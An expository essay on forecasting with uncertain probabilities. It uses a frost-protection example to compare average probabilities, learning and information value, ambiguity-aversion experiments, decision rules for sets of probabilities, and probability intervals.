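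Average probabilities can also be insufficient when a decision depends on several events at once. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that recommends two films to a viewer who belongs to one of two equally likely types. The first pair has one film for each type, which that type is almost certain to like and the other type is almost certain to dislike, so each film has a 50% chance of pleasing the viewer. The second pair also has one film for each type, but that type has a 73% chance of liking it and the other type has a 50% chance, or about 62% on average. A service that picks the films with the highest individual chances will recommend the second pair, and the viewer will have about a 13% chance of disliking both. With the first pair, the viewer is almost certain to like one.

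### What one frost says about the next

Repetition also lets the grower learn. Suppose frost comes on the first night. The three models gave it chances of 5%, 10% and 45%, so by Bayes' rule their weights are now in the ratio 5 to 10 to 45, or 1/12, 1/6 and 3/4. The forecast for the second night becomes:

(1/12 × 5%) + (1/6 × 10%) + (3/4 × 45%) = 36%

That is above the 30% threshold, so the grower should protect the crop. If the first night is mild, the weights are in the ratio 95 to 90 to 55, and the forecast falls to 16%. The long-record forecaster has no rival models to re-weight, so that forecast stays at 20% after either result.

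The grower who can revise the decision expects to lose 20 on the first night. On the second night, this grower has a 20% chance of paying 30 and otherwise loses 16 on average, for an expected loss of about 18.8. The saving over the two nights is 1.2, which is small because there are only two nights and the decision changes only after a frost.

Howard concludes more generally that unless you are certain a coin is fair, seeing it land on heads must make you think heads more likely next time. In his nuclear example, when one plant fails in a group with a low failure probability, the probability that a second will fail can rise significantly. An operator who has only the average probability for each plant cannot tell how much to worry about the others after one fails.

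The chance to learn can also be a reason to prefer the option with the less certain probability. For example, a grower might have an old frost spray that works half the time and a new one that works either 90% or 10% of the time, with both rates equally likely. For a single use, the sprays are equally good. Over two uses, the grower should try the new one first. If it works, the chance that it works again is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If it fails, the grower can go back to the old one. The expected number of successes is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.16, against 1 for using the old spray twice. Statisticians call such problems bandits, after slot machines. Wen and colleagues show that accurate predictions for one outcome at a time are not enough to make good choices in these problems.

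### Paying to find out more

A grower may be able to learn something before the first decision. The earlier calculation found that discovering which model is right would be worth up to 5 to this grower, and nothing if 20% already reflects everything anyone could learn. The value also depends heavily on the cost of protection, even though the forecast is the same:

| Cost of protection | Average loss using the 20% | Average loss knowing the right model | Value of finding out |
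|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 20 | 11.7 | 8.3 |
| 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 45 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The third column shows the average of the three results when the grower takes the cheaper action under each model. At a cost of 20, that average is (5 + 10 + 20)/3 = 11.7. At a cost of 5 or 45, the grower would take the same action whichever model is right, and so has no reason to pay to find out which one is.

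*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same idea to measure ambiguity in general, as the expected reduction in loss from learning the true probabilities before predicting. If the loss is the Brier score, this equals the average squared distance of the possible probabilities from their mean, which is 0.032 for the three frost models. That figure is the same for every grower in the table, but the value of finding out the true probability ranges from 0 to 8.3. A user therefore cannot tell from a general measure of ambiguity whether further study is worth the fee.

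As *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) explains, the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that under broad conditions free evidence cannot lower a person's expected utility, although the guarantee can fail when other people respond strategically. Howard adds an upper limit, which is that knowing whether the event will happen is worth at least as much as knowing its definitive probability. With a perfect frost forecast, our grower would pay 30 on 20% of nights, or 6 on average, so the forecast is worth 14.

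The long-record forecast raises a difficulty, since someone with enough data could probably improve on its 20% too. Pearl gives the example of a bell that rings if and only if a coin lands on heads. Listening for the bell would move your probability to 0 or 1, yet nobody feels less sure of the 50% because the bell exists. He therefore measures confidence only by the possible causes of an event that might shift its probability, and leaves out consequences such as the bell.

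Pearl takes a second example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter. A patient at a referral clinic has a 10% chance of gastric cancer, judging only from how common it is there. A doctor may not want to act until the patient has answered many more questions. If the probability is still 10% after that, the doctor may reasonably perform an endoscopy, because nothing else is likely to change it. Pearl asks about a patient who refuses to answer. The refusal settles the decision because there is no longer any reason to wait, even though the doctor is no more confident in the 10%. So users need to know how far the probability could move with information they can get in time. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) likewise gives the chance to put off a decision as a case where uncertainty about the probability may be valuable to users.

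### Adding evidence of one's own

In the last case, the grower knows something the forecaster does not. The average probability is sometimes still enough for the grower to use that knowledge. Suppose the grower notices a sign at dusk that is twice as common before frost as before a mild night, whichever model is right. The odds of frost rise from 20:80 to 40:80, or a 33% chance. The grower can do this calculation with either forecast and should protect the crop in both cases.

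The average probability is not enough if the grower has evidence that bears on the probability itself. Suppose the forecaster's 20% comes from a record of similar nights, and the grower has a separate record of ten such nights, six of them with frost. If the forecaster counted 2 frosts in 10 nights, the combined record is 8 in 20, or 40%, and the grower should protect the crop. If the forecaster counted 200 in 1,000, the combined record is 206 in 1,010, or 20.4%, and the grower should not. A grower who sees only "20%" and averages it with their own 60% will get 40% in both cases, and will waste money on protection in the second.

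Baron (1987), in *Second-Order Probabilities and Belief Functions*, gives a formula for combining two sources' estimates of a probability. Each source supplies a weight for every possible value of the probability. If both sources started with no opinion and their evidence is independent, the formula multiplies the two weights for each value and rescales the results to sum to one. In his example, an auditor who has not seen a company's last three quarterly reports gives it a 90% chance of bankruptcy, but can imagine those reports changing the figure a lot. Another auditor, who has seen only those three reports, gives a 55% chance and expects the other reports to change it little. If the two are equally credible, the combined estimate should be closer to 55%.

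The formula also applies to the three frost models. If the grower's experience supports the 45% model four times as strongly as either of the others, the weights become 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6, and the average rises to 32.5%, enough to justify protection. A grower who knows only that the models average 20% cannot make this correction.

Baron also mentions users for whom the probability itself matters. For example, a law may require the probability of a nuclear accident to be below some limit. The current average may meet the limit, but if further evidence could push the estimate above it, nobody can guarantee that the plant will stay within the law.

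### Which users still need more, and whether they need new probabilities

The average probability is enough for anyone who faces a single decision with no time to learn, and for anyone whose losses add up over many decisions, so long as they cannot adjust as they go. Many users of an ordinary overnight frost forecast are close to one of these cases. The average is not enough for a user whose losses compound, who can change course after the first result, who can wait or pay for information, or who has other evidence about the probability. These users do better if they can tell the two 20% forecasts apart, even if they have no dislike of ambiguity and only want to minimise expected loss.

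But the cases of repetition, learning and information don't show that anything is wrong with ordinary probability. Kyburg (1987), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, argues that a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of events, can always replace probabilities of probabilities. The table for two nights, for example, contains only ordinary probabilities of frost, not probabilities of models. Dividing the 7.2% chance of two frosts by the 20% chance of frost on the first night again gives a 36% chance of a second frost after a first. To value further study, the forecaster can add its possible results to the list of events. Pearl makes a similar point with a football match. A fan who gives a win 53% overall, and also says how the chance would change with the weather, a star player's suspension and a promised bonus, has already said how unsure the 53% is.

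Those three cases therefore count against publishing one number per event, not against precise probabilities. Wen and colleagues prove that when a decision depends on several outcomes, accurate joint probabilities for those outcomes are enough to make it well.

In practice, joint forecasts grow quickly with the number of nights. For thirty nights, a forecaster who thinks the order of the frosts is irrelevant needs a probability for each total from 0 to 30. If the order matters, the forecaster needs one for each of more than a billion sequences. Three possible probabilities and their weights carry the same information as the shorter list and are much easier to read, so even someone who agrees with Savage has good reason to publish them. Evidence held by the user is harder to include in a joint forecast, because the forecaster would have to anticipate whatever each user might know. A forecaster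 who cannot weight the models cannot supply either the average or the joint probabilities.

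## Ambiguity aversion and rules for choosing with several probabilities

The average probability is enough for a single decision only if the user prefers the option with the higher expected utility. Many people choose differently when they doubt the probabilities, and economists and philosophers have proposed several rules that describe or justify these choices. A grower who follows one of these rules may protect the crop when the first forecaster says 20% but not when the second does, even if the decision is for a single night and there is nothing more to learn.

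### Ellsberg's urns

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg posed a series of bets on two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with an unknown mixture. Most people he asked did not mind which colour they bet on. But when he let them choose the urn, most chose the known one, whether the bet was on red or on black.

No single probability fits both choices. Let p be your probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. If you would rather bet on red in the known urn, p must be below 50%. If you would also rather bet on black there, 1 − p must be below 50%, so p must be above 50%. Fear of losing cannot explain the choices either, because every bet has the same prize and the same loss.

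Ellsberg's other example is a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. He asked people to choose between bets A and B, and then between C and D:

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People often chose A and D. Choosing A over B suggests they think black is less likely than red, but choosing D over C suggests they think black is more likely. The two pairs differ only in what yellow pays, and within each pair yellow pays the same on both bets. Under the sure-thing principle, an axiom of Savage's theory, a choice between two options should not depend on outcomes in which they pay the same.

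Ellsberg tried the bets on economists and statisticians who knew the axioms. Gérard Debreu and Paul Samuelson obeyed them, or said they would. Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully, Howard Raiffa broke them and felt guilty, and Savage himself, when Ellsberg last tested him, wanted to stand by choices that broke his own axiom. Ellsberg concluded that those who broke the axioms were responding to the quality of their information as well as to the prizes and the likelihoods. He called this quality ambiguity and thought it depended on the amount, type and reliability of the information and on how far its sources agreed. The three conflicting frost models clearly fit that description.

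### How common ambiguity aversion is

Ellsberg's evidence was informal, but many laboratories have since run his bets with real money. Oechssler and Roomets (2014) surveyed 40 such experiments in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*. The share of people whose choices were ambiguity averse ranged from 8% to 93%, with a mean of 57%. Some of these people may have been indifferent and chosen the urn with known odds to break the tie. In the experiments that checked for a strict preference, the mean was 51%.

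People might also avoid the unknown urn because they suspect the experimenter of rigging it. To remove this worry, Oechssler and Roomets had subjects hammer nails into a board that formed the back of a machine. Rubber balls bounced down between the nails into bags, and the number in each bag determined how many marbles of each unknown colour went into the urn, so not even the experimenters could know the likely mixture. About 40% of subjects still avoided the unknown colours, roughly the same share as with an urn that someone could have rigged, while about 25% preferred them. The result is relevant to weather forecasts because they also involve uncertainty that nobody has manipulated.

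Some experiments may understate ambiguity aversion because researchers often ask several questions and pay out on one at random. A subject who bets on red in one question and on black in another then has a 50% chance of winning overall, whatever the mixture of the two colors. *Randomize at your own Risk* tested for this effect, and its results suggest that about half of the ambiguity-averse subjects treated the questions as one combined bet.

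Ellsberg's bets offer an even chance of a gain, whereas a frost forecast usually concerns a fairly unlikely loss. Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015), in *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, gave 501 people choices between a bag of coloured chips with a known mixture and one with an unknown mixture. Some people could win €20 and others could lose €20, with a chance of one in two or one in ten. In each of the four cases, 63% to 78% of people were close to neutral towards ambiguity. The others tended to avoid ambiguity for even-chance gains and unlikely losses, and to seek it for unlikely gains and even-chance losses. Baillon and Bleichrodt (2015), in *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses*, found the same fourfold pattern with bets on stock indices.

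The relevant case for frost is an unlikely loss, for which the evidence is thin. Of the 73 people Kocher and colleagues tested on it, 63% chose the unknown bag. Only 25 of the 73 were clearly not neutral, and 72% of those chose the known bag. In *Off the Charts*, l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018) tested 2,939 students in 30 countries and found ambiguity aversion for gains in every country, much weaker aversion for losses, and little sign of ambiguity seeking in any case.

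People may also seek ambiguity in areas they know well. Chip Heath and Amos Tversky reported in 1991 that people who felt knowledgeable about a subject, such as football or politics, would rather bet on their own judgment than on a chance device equally likely to win. On other subjects, they preferred the chance device. An experienced grower might therefore welcome a vague frost forecast that leaves room for local knowledge. Craig Fox and Tversky found in 1995 that ambiguity aversion mostly disappears when people judge an ambiguous bet on its own instead of beside a clear one, so it may have little effect on growers, most of whom see one forecast at a time.

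Averages also hide large differences between people. In *The Distribution of Ambiguity Attitudes* (2021), von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann offered almost 2,200 Dutch people bets on the stock market and on a wheel of fortune with known odds. They sorted the participants into four groups, each with 20–30% of the sample. One group came close to maximising expected utility, one was ambiguity averse and one was slightly ambiguity seeking. The fourth group made so many errors that its choices revealed little.

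Individual ambiguity aversion is hard to predict. The best model that l'Haridon and colleagues built from people's observable characteristics explained 3% of the variation between individuals. *Ambiguity attitudes* (2015), a survey of the experiments, reports mixed evidence on how these attitudes relate to behavior outside the laboratory, although von Gaudecker and colleagues found that their ambiguity-averse group held the least risky investments. Forecasters cannot assume that their users are or are not ambiguity averse.

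### Choosing by the worst case

Someone who prefers the known urn for both colours behaves as if they had several probabilities in mind. Suppose they think the share of red balls in the unknown urn could be anything from 40% to 60%. In the worst case, a bet on red has a 40% chance of winning, and so does a bet on black, although the worst mixture for one bet is the best for the other. If they judge each bet by its worst case, both look worse than the known 50%.

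The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this idea into a rule in 1989. *Market Making with Model Uncertainty* (Roh and Ye, 2015) describes the rule and applies it to a betting market. For each option, you work out the expected utility under every probability in your set and keep the lowest result. You then choose the option whose lowest result is highest. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's choices satisfy six axioms if and only if the person follows this rule for some set of probabilities.

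One of the axioms is a preference for hedging. Dean and Ortoleva explain in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging* that a person with this preference who is indifferent between two uncertain options prefers a random mixture of them to either one alone. With the unknown urn, you could flip a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black, which would give you exactly a one-half chance of winning whatever the urn contained. Under expected utility, a mixture of two equally good options is exactly as good as either one.

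For the first frost forecast, the worst case without protection is the third model, with an average loss of 45. Protection costs 30 under all three models, so a grower who follows the worst-case rule protects the crop. The second forecast gives only one probability, 20%, so the same grower leaves the crop uncovered.

This grower needs only the upper bound of the first forecast, 45%, so a forecaster who has no credible weights for the models can still be useful. But because the grower's rule doesn't use weights, the decision can depend on an unlikely model. If the 45% model deserved a weight of only 1%, and the other two shared the rest equally, the average chance of frost would be 7.9%, and the grower would still pay for protection. The choice of models to include therefore effectively determines this grower's decision.

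### Less extreme rules

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed taking a weighted average of the worst and best cases. For our grower, the best case is an average loss of 5. If the worst case has weight a, the grower compares 45a + 5(1 − a) with 30 and protects the crop when a is above 0.625. A grower using this rule needs both the upper and the lower bound.

Ellsberg preferred to mix the worst case with the average, giving the average more weight when a person has more confidence in it. If that weight is ρ, the grower compares 20ρ + 45(1 − ρ) with 30 and protects the crop when ρ is below 0.6. With full confidence in the average, this rule is the same as maximising expected utility.

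Minimax regret, which Savage described in 1951, means choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse you do than someone who knew which model was right. If the third model is right, a grower who leaves the crop uncovered loses 45 on average when protection would have cost 30, a regret of 15. If the first model is right, a grower who protects pays 30 when the average loss would have been 5, a regret of 25. The maximum regret is smaller without protection, so the grower leaves the crop uncovered. With only two options, the rule amounts to comparing the cost of protection with the midpoint between the bounds on average loss, which is 25.

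An awkward feature of minimax regret is that an option the grower does not take can change the choice between the other two. Suppose someone offers a package for 37.5 that includes protection and pays out 50 if frost comes. Under the third model, its average cost is only 15, so the regret of leaving the crop uncovered rises from 15 to 30. Under the first model, the package's average cost is 35, which is 30 more than leaving the crop uncovered, so its maximum regret is also 30. The maximum regret of ordinary protection is still 25, so the rule now selects it.

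The smooth model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, uses the weights on the probabilities. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (Schmidt, 2019) gives its formula as the weighted average of φ(U), where U is the expected utility under one possible probability and φ expresses the person's attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, only the average probability matters, but if φ curves downwards, low values of U count for more than their weight.

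One way to apply the smooth model to the grower is to raise each model's average loss to a power, average the results and take the corresponding root. With squares, this gives √((5² + 10² + 45²)/3) = 26.8, which is below 30, so the grower does not protect. With cubes, it gives 31.3, so the grower protects. The decision changes at a power of about 2.7. The forecast is the same in both cases, and the power reflects only how much the grower dislikes ambiguity.

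Schmidt tested which rules describe people best by letting them spread lottery tickets between an event and its opposite. Someone who maximises expected utility puts all the tickets on one side, except when the odds make the two sides equally good. Someone who follows the worst-case rule hedges completely over a range of odds, so that the chance of winning does not depend on the event. Only a small share of participants hedged completely, while many hedged in part, which fits the smooth model better. Participants also hedged almost as much on a stock index and on another participant's behavior as on an Ellsberg urn, so ambiguity aversion is not confined to artificial bets.

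### Rules that permit more than one choice

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley thought that a set of probabilities may fail to settle a decision. Under Levi's 1974 rule, an option is permissible if it is best under at least one probability in the set. Leaving the crop uncovered is best under the 5% and 10% models, and protecting it is best under the 45% model, so the grower may do either.

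Walley's rule, from 1991, forbids an option only if another single option is better under every probability in the set. His rule and Levi's agree when there are two options but can differ when there are three. Suppose the grower can also buy a partial cover that costs 20 and cuts the loss from a frost to 40. At a 5% chance of frost it costs 22 on average, which is less than full protection. At 45% it costs 38, which is less than leaving the crop uncovered. Walley's rule permits the partial cover because neither alternative is better at every probability between 5% and 45%, but Levi's forbids it because it is never the cheapest of the three at any probability in that range.

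A user of either rule still has to choose among the permissible options. Levi allowed a further test, such as comparing the worst outcomes. The grower's worst outcome is a loss of 30 with protection and 100 without, so the grower would protect.

| Rule | What the grower needs | Protects the crop if protection costs less than | Decision at a cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Average | 20 | Do not protect |
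| Worst case | Upper bound | 45 | Protect |
| Weighted worst and best cases | Both bounds | 5 + 40a | Protect if a is above 0.625 |
| Ellsberg's rule | Average and upper bound | 45 − 25ρ | Protect if ρ is below 0.6 |
| Minimax regret | Both bounds | 25 | Do not protect |
| Smooth model, squares | Each probability and its weight | 26.8 | Do not protect |
| Smooth model, cubes | Each probability and its weight | 31.3 | Protect |
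| Levi and Walley | The set of probabilities | 5 (either choice permitted from 5 to 45) | Either |

Several of these rules need only the lowest and highest chance of frost, because the grower's average loss rises steadily with that chance and so is smallest and largest at the ends of the range. Separate bounds for each event are no longer enough when the decision depends on more than one. If the grower knows only that each of two nights has a 5–45% chance of frost, the chance of frost on both could be anything from 0 to 45%. In the earlier two-night example, that chance was at most 20.25% under all three models. A grower whose business would not survive two frosts needs the models' joint forecasts, even if the grower cares only about the worst case.

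### Whether ambiguity aversion is reasonable

A person who violates Savage's axioms may have made a mistake, or the axioms may be too strict. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes ambiguity aversion as violating "the key rationality axioms", but showing that it is unreasonable requires showing that it causes some harm.

Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 that if you choose the colour by flipping a coin, the unknown urn gives you exactly the same 50% chance as the known urn, so it would be foolish to pay extra for the known one. This is a good argument against many choices people make in laboratories, but it does not help a grower, who always loses from frost and cannot take the other side of the bet. If the grower flipped a coin to decide whether to protect, the average loss in the worst case would be (30 + 45)/2 = 37.5, which is worse than the loss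 of 30 from protecting.

In *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) tested a version of Raiffa's idea. One urn held 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mixture. A winning bet on white, green or yellow paid $10. The experimenters would first draw two balls from the unknown urn, putting the first back before drawing the second, and people had to plan their bet for each possible result. If the draws were one green and one yellow, a bet on white would win 49% of the time. A person could instead plan to bet on whichever colour came first. The two orders are equally likely whatever the mixture, so this plan wins half the time.

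Betting on white after either mixed result is therefore worse for every possible mixture, and no one who follows the worst-case rule or the smooth model would do it. Yet 17 of the 27 participants did, and 15 of those 17 said they would also have bet on white without seeing any draws. The group was small, but the result suggests that many people who avoid the unknown urn are not following any of these rules. They may just dislike betting when they do not know the odds. *Information gaps for risk and ambiguity* gives a similar explanation, attributing the aversion mainly to the discomfort of thinking about unanswered questions.

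In a 2009 critique of the field, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued that the formal rules lead to absurd behavior when decisions are made over time. One problem is that people who follow the rules may refuse free information. Suppose a ticket costs 40 and pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads. It is worth 50 on average, so even someone who follows the worst-case rule will buy it. Before they do, a friend who has seen both the coin and a ball drawn from an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls offers to say whether they "match", meaning heads with red or tails with black.

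Suppose this buyer thinks the urn's share of red balls could be anything from 10% to 90%. If the friend reports a match, the chance of heads becomes the share of red balls; otherwise, it becomes the share of black balls. Either answer turns a definite 50% into a range of 10–90%, so the ticket's worst-case value falls to 10 and the buyer turns it down. Because the buyer can foresee this, they would pay up to 10 not to hear the report. Good's theorem, that free evidence cannot lower expected utility, does not apply to people who choose by other rules.

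Under the worst-case rule, a person's choices can also reverse when they learn more. Suppose someone holds bet C, on red or yellow, in the three-colour urn. They prefer D, on black or yellow, because D is sure to have a two-thirds chance of winning and C might have only one third, so they pay $1 to swap. They then learn whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets pay $100, and they are $1 poorer than if they had kept C. If it is not, their bet now wins only on black, which might have no chance, while red has a chance of at least one third. So they pay another $1 to swap back and end up $2 poorer.

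Marciano Siniscalchi replied to Al-Najjar and Weinstein in the same year that such people need not be so short-sighted. Someone who knows they will swap back later will see that paying for D is pointless, and will keep C. Refusing information is reasonable on the same view. The ticket buyer objects only to being free to act on the friend's news later in a way they now think unwise. If they could commit to buying the ticket, the news would do no harm.

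This reply removes the sure loss, but the person still cannot get D, which they think better, without some way to bind themselves. They could resolve to stick with D whatever they learn, but then they would have to care about what a yellow ball would have won them, even after learning that the ball is not yellow. Siniscalchi accepted that one must either live with changing preferences or give up the Ellsberg choices, and thought the first no worse. The grower in the frost example does not face this problem on a single night, but might when forecasts arrive in stages.

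The philosopher Adam Elga made a similar case against sets of probabilities in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose someone offers you two bets, one right after the other, and you know in advance about both. The first costs you $10 if some event happens and pays you $15 if it does not. The second pays you $15 if the event happens and costs you $10 if it does not. Taking both gives you $5 for sure, so it would be silly to turn both down. Anyone with a single probability will take at least one, because the first is favourable at any probability below 60% and the second at any above 40%.

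Now suppose your probabilities range from 10% to 80%. The first bet might lose you $5 on average and the second $7.50, so if you judge each bet by its worst case, you will refuse both. Elga argued that no plausible rule for people with sets of probabilities avoids this.

Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, among other defenders of such sets, answered in 2014 that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people who use them can make sensible sequences of choices. Under the worst-case rule, for example, if you take the first bet, you will also take the second, because it turns a possible loss into a certain $5. If you look ahead, you will take the first bet, because accepting it leads to $5 and refusing it leads to nothing. Levi's and Walley's rules are harder to defend, since each permits you to refuse the first bet and then the second. A defender can reply that you should choose between whole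 plans, and that refusing both bets is not the best plan under any probability. Elga had already objected that someone who has turned down the first bet has the same prospects as someone offered only the second, so it is odd if only one of them may refuse it.

Gilboa, Schmeidler and Andrew Postlewaite defended ambiguity aversion on different grounds in 2009. Savage's axioms require a person to act on some probability but do not help them choose a good one. They argued that if the evidence does not support any particular figure, picking one to be consistent is no more rational than admitting that you do not have one. Critics can reply that the grower has to act anyway, and that any action will look like a bet on some probability.

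Both sides have a point, and which one applies to the grower depends mostly on whether the weights can be justified. If the forecaster has good reason to find the three models equally credible, a grower who always protects on nights like this one pays 30 to avoid an average loss of 20. The extra 10 a night only relieves doubt about the probability, since a grower who fears a ruinous loss can already allow for that in the utilities. If nobody can defend any weights, there is no average loss to compare with 30, and a cautious rule is a reasonable way to choose, though not the only one. Minimax regret and a weighted mixture of the best and worst cases use the same bounds, but a grower who gives the worst case a weight of 0.7 will protect where one who minimises regret will not.

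### Forecasting for users whose rules are unknown

A weather service that publishes a probability does not need to know its users' costs, and it can leave their attitudes to ambiguity to them in the same way. Growers with protection costs below 5 or above 45 will make the same choice under every rule in the table, so the difference between the models does not affect their decision. Between 20 and 45, growers who maximise expected utility will leave the crop uncovered, while those who follow the worst-case rule will protect it. If a forecaster gives only the average, the second group cannot apply their rule, and the forecaster has in effect chosen expected utility for them.

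Reporting a higher number to help cautious users, such as 40% instead of 20%, would be a mistake. A grower who wants the lowest average loss, and for whom protection costs 35, would then pay 35 to avoid an average loss of 20. The forecasts would also be badly calibrated, since frost would follow far fewer than 40% of them.

Whether a higher probability is more cautious depends on the decision. Some wineries make sweet wine from frozen grapes and need a frost to harvest. Suppose such a winery can hire pickers for 15 and will earn 100 if frost comes. The average probability of 20% favours hiring them, because the expected earnings of 20 exceed the cost. The winery's worst case is the 5% model, under which hiring brings an expected loss. Choosing by the worst case therefore requires the lower bound for the winery and the upper bound for the grower.

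If a forecaster publishes all three probabilities with their weights, every user in the table has enough information to decide about one night. The average and both bounds are enough for everyone except users of the smooth model. A forecaster who cannot defend any weights can still publish the three probabilities, which are enough for everyone except users whose rules need an average or a weighted distribution. With or without weights, users need to know how the forecaster chose the models, because a grower who follows the worst-case rule will act on the most extreme one, even if the forecaster thinks it is unlikely to be right.

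## Probability intervals

A probability interval gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of an event. A forecaster who has three frost models but cannot justify any weights for combining them can still publish the lowest and highest probabilities the models give, such as "between 5% and 45%". These bounds also determine the interval for a night without frost, which is 55% to 95%. A single probability is the special case in which the two bounds are equal.

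### What the bounds can mean

The forecaster may mean that the credible models give chances from 5% to 45%. A weighted average of the three frost models can take any value in that range but none outside it, so it is reasonable to include 30% even though no model gives it. This kind of interval does not allow for all the models being wrong.

The forecaster may instead mean a 90% range from a second-order distribution, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of their belief about the probability. Suppose a forecaster starts by thinking every long-run share of frosts is equally likely. After 2 frosts in 10 similar nights, the 90% range is about 8% to 47%, and after 200 in 1,000 it is 18% to 22%.

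Such a range can leave out a value that matters. If a forecaster gives 96% weight to a 2% chance of frost and 4% weight to a 90% chance, the range shrinks to a single value, 2%, although the average probability is 5.5%. A grower who protects the crop whenever the chance of frost is above 4% should protect it in this case, but would not if they relied on the range.

### Buying and selling prices

A third meaning comes from betting. The lower bound is the most you would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and the upper bound is the least you would sell it for. De Finetti assumed that if you are unwilling to buy a bet at some price, you must be willing to sell it at that price, which makes the two bounds equal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, the statistician C. A. B. Smith questioned this assumption in 1961, and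 Walley built a full theory on separate buying and selling prices in 1991.

The prices for the frost forecast follow from what a ticket is worth under each model, which is 5, 10 or 45 cents. The table shows the forecaster's average gain per ticket, in cents:

| Deal | If the chance is 5% | If it is 10% | If it is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy at 5 cents | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| Buy at 20 cents | −15 | −10 | 25 |
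| Sell at 20 cents | 15 | 10 | −25 |
| Sell at 45 cents | 40 | 35 | 0 |

At 20 cents, buying loses money on average under at least one model, and selling does under at least one other. To avoid this, the forecaster must buy at 5 cents or less and sell at 45 cents or more.

In *Randomness is Inherently Imprecise*, De Cooman and De Bock (2021) turn these prices into a game with three players. Forecaster announces an interval and must honour its prices for any number of tickets. Sceptic chooses which deals to take, if any, and may combine them. Reality then decides whether the event happens. If Forecaster announces 5% to 45%, Sceptic can buy a frost ticket for 45 cents, gaining 55 cents if frost comes and losing 45 if it does not. Sceptic can also sell Forecaster a ticket for 5 cents, gaining 5 cents on a mild night and losing 95 on a frosty one. Sceptic can make exactly those bets that bring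 no average gain at any probability in the interval. If the true chance is 60%, outside the interval, Sceptic can buy at 45 cents and gain 15 cents on average.

The width of the interval is the gap between the prices at which Forecaster will buy and sell a ticket. With a width of zero, such as 20% to 20%, the two prices are the same, as de Finetti required. With a width of one, from 0% to 100%, Forecaster will buy a ticket only if it is free and sell one only for the full $1 it might pay. Such a forecast, which De Cooman and De Bock call vacuous, commits Forecaster to nothing. For the frost forecast, a frost ticket costs 45 cents and a ticket on a mild night costs 95 cents. Together they cost $1.40 and are certain to pay $1, and the extra 40 cents is the width of the interval.

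The prices are closely related to the range across models. If a person's prices meet simple consistency conditions, there is a set of probabilities whose lowest and highest averages match them. But different sets can lead to the same prices. For example, a forecaster whose only models gave 5% and 45% would quote the same prices as one who also had the 10% model.

Jon Williamson, who defends single betting rates, objects that people can refuse every bet except on very favourable terms, so their prices need not reveal what they believe. A forecaster who has a long record and is sure the probability is 20% might still buy at 15 cents and sell at 25 to make a living. The philosopher Mark Kaplan replied to a related demand for single numbers that being forced to name a number does not mean you have a reason for it. Both are right, so a user who reads an interval as a pair of prices needs to know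 that the gap comes from doubt about the probability, not a desire for profit.

### Where the bounds come from

Forecasters can get probability bounds from an expert without asking for any numbers. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, gives the example of a football match. An expert judges that the home team is no more likely to win than not to win, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a loss. These comparisons put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a loss between 0 and 1/3.

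Getting experts to give a range with a stated level of confidence is harder. In a study by Teigen and Jørgensen, described in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, software developers estimated how long various tasks would take, and their ranges were equally wide whether they were asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. These ranges were for durations, but the result is a reason to doubt that an expert's "90% range" for a probability contains 90% of the expert's belief.

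The economist Charles Manski derives bounds from data and explicit assumptions. His *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) criticises "incredible certitude", the habit of making exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions. Manski (2014) gives the example of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for the US Congress. In 2010 it reported, with no measure of uncertainty, that the health-care reform would cut deficits by $138 billion over ten years. Manski proposed publishing a range instead. He explained on VoxEU that the range would show how the estimate changes with the assumptions. It would not be a statistical confidence interval, because the main doubt is about which assumptions are realistic.

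The budget estimate is a quantity, but Manski's method works for probabilities too. Suppose a forecaster has 100 past nights like tonight, but the thermometer failed on 20 of them. Frost came on 16 of the other 80. If all the missing nights were mild, frost came on 16% of the nights, and if they were all frosty, it came on 36%. The width of 20 percentage points is simply the share of missing nights, and collecting more data with the same faulty thermometer would not reduce it. The forecaster can then add assumptions:

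| Assumption about the missing nights | Chance of frost | Choice if the threshold is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16–36% | Unsettled |
| At most half were frosty | 16–26% | Do not protect |
| Frost was at least as common as on recorded nights | 20–36% | Unsettled |
| Frost was exactly as common as on recorded nights | 20% | Do not protect |

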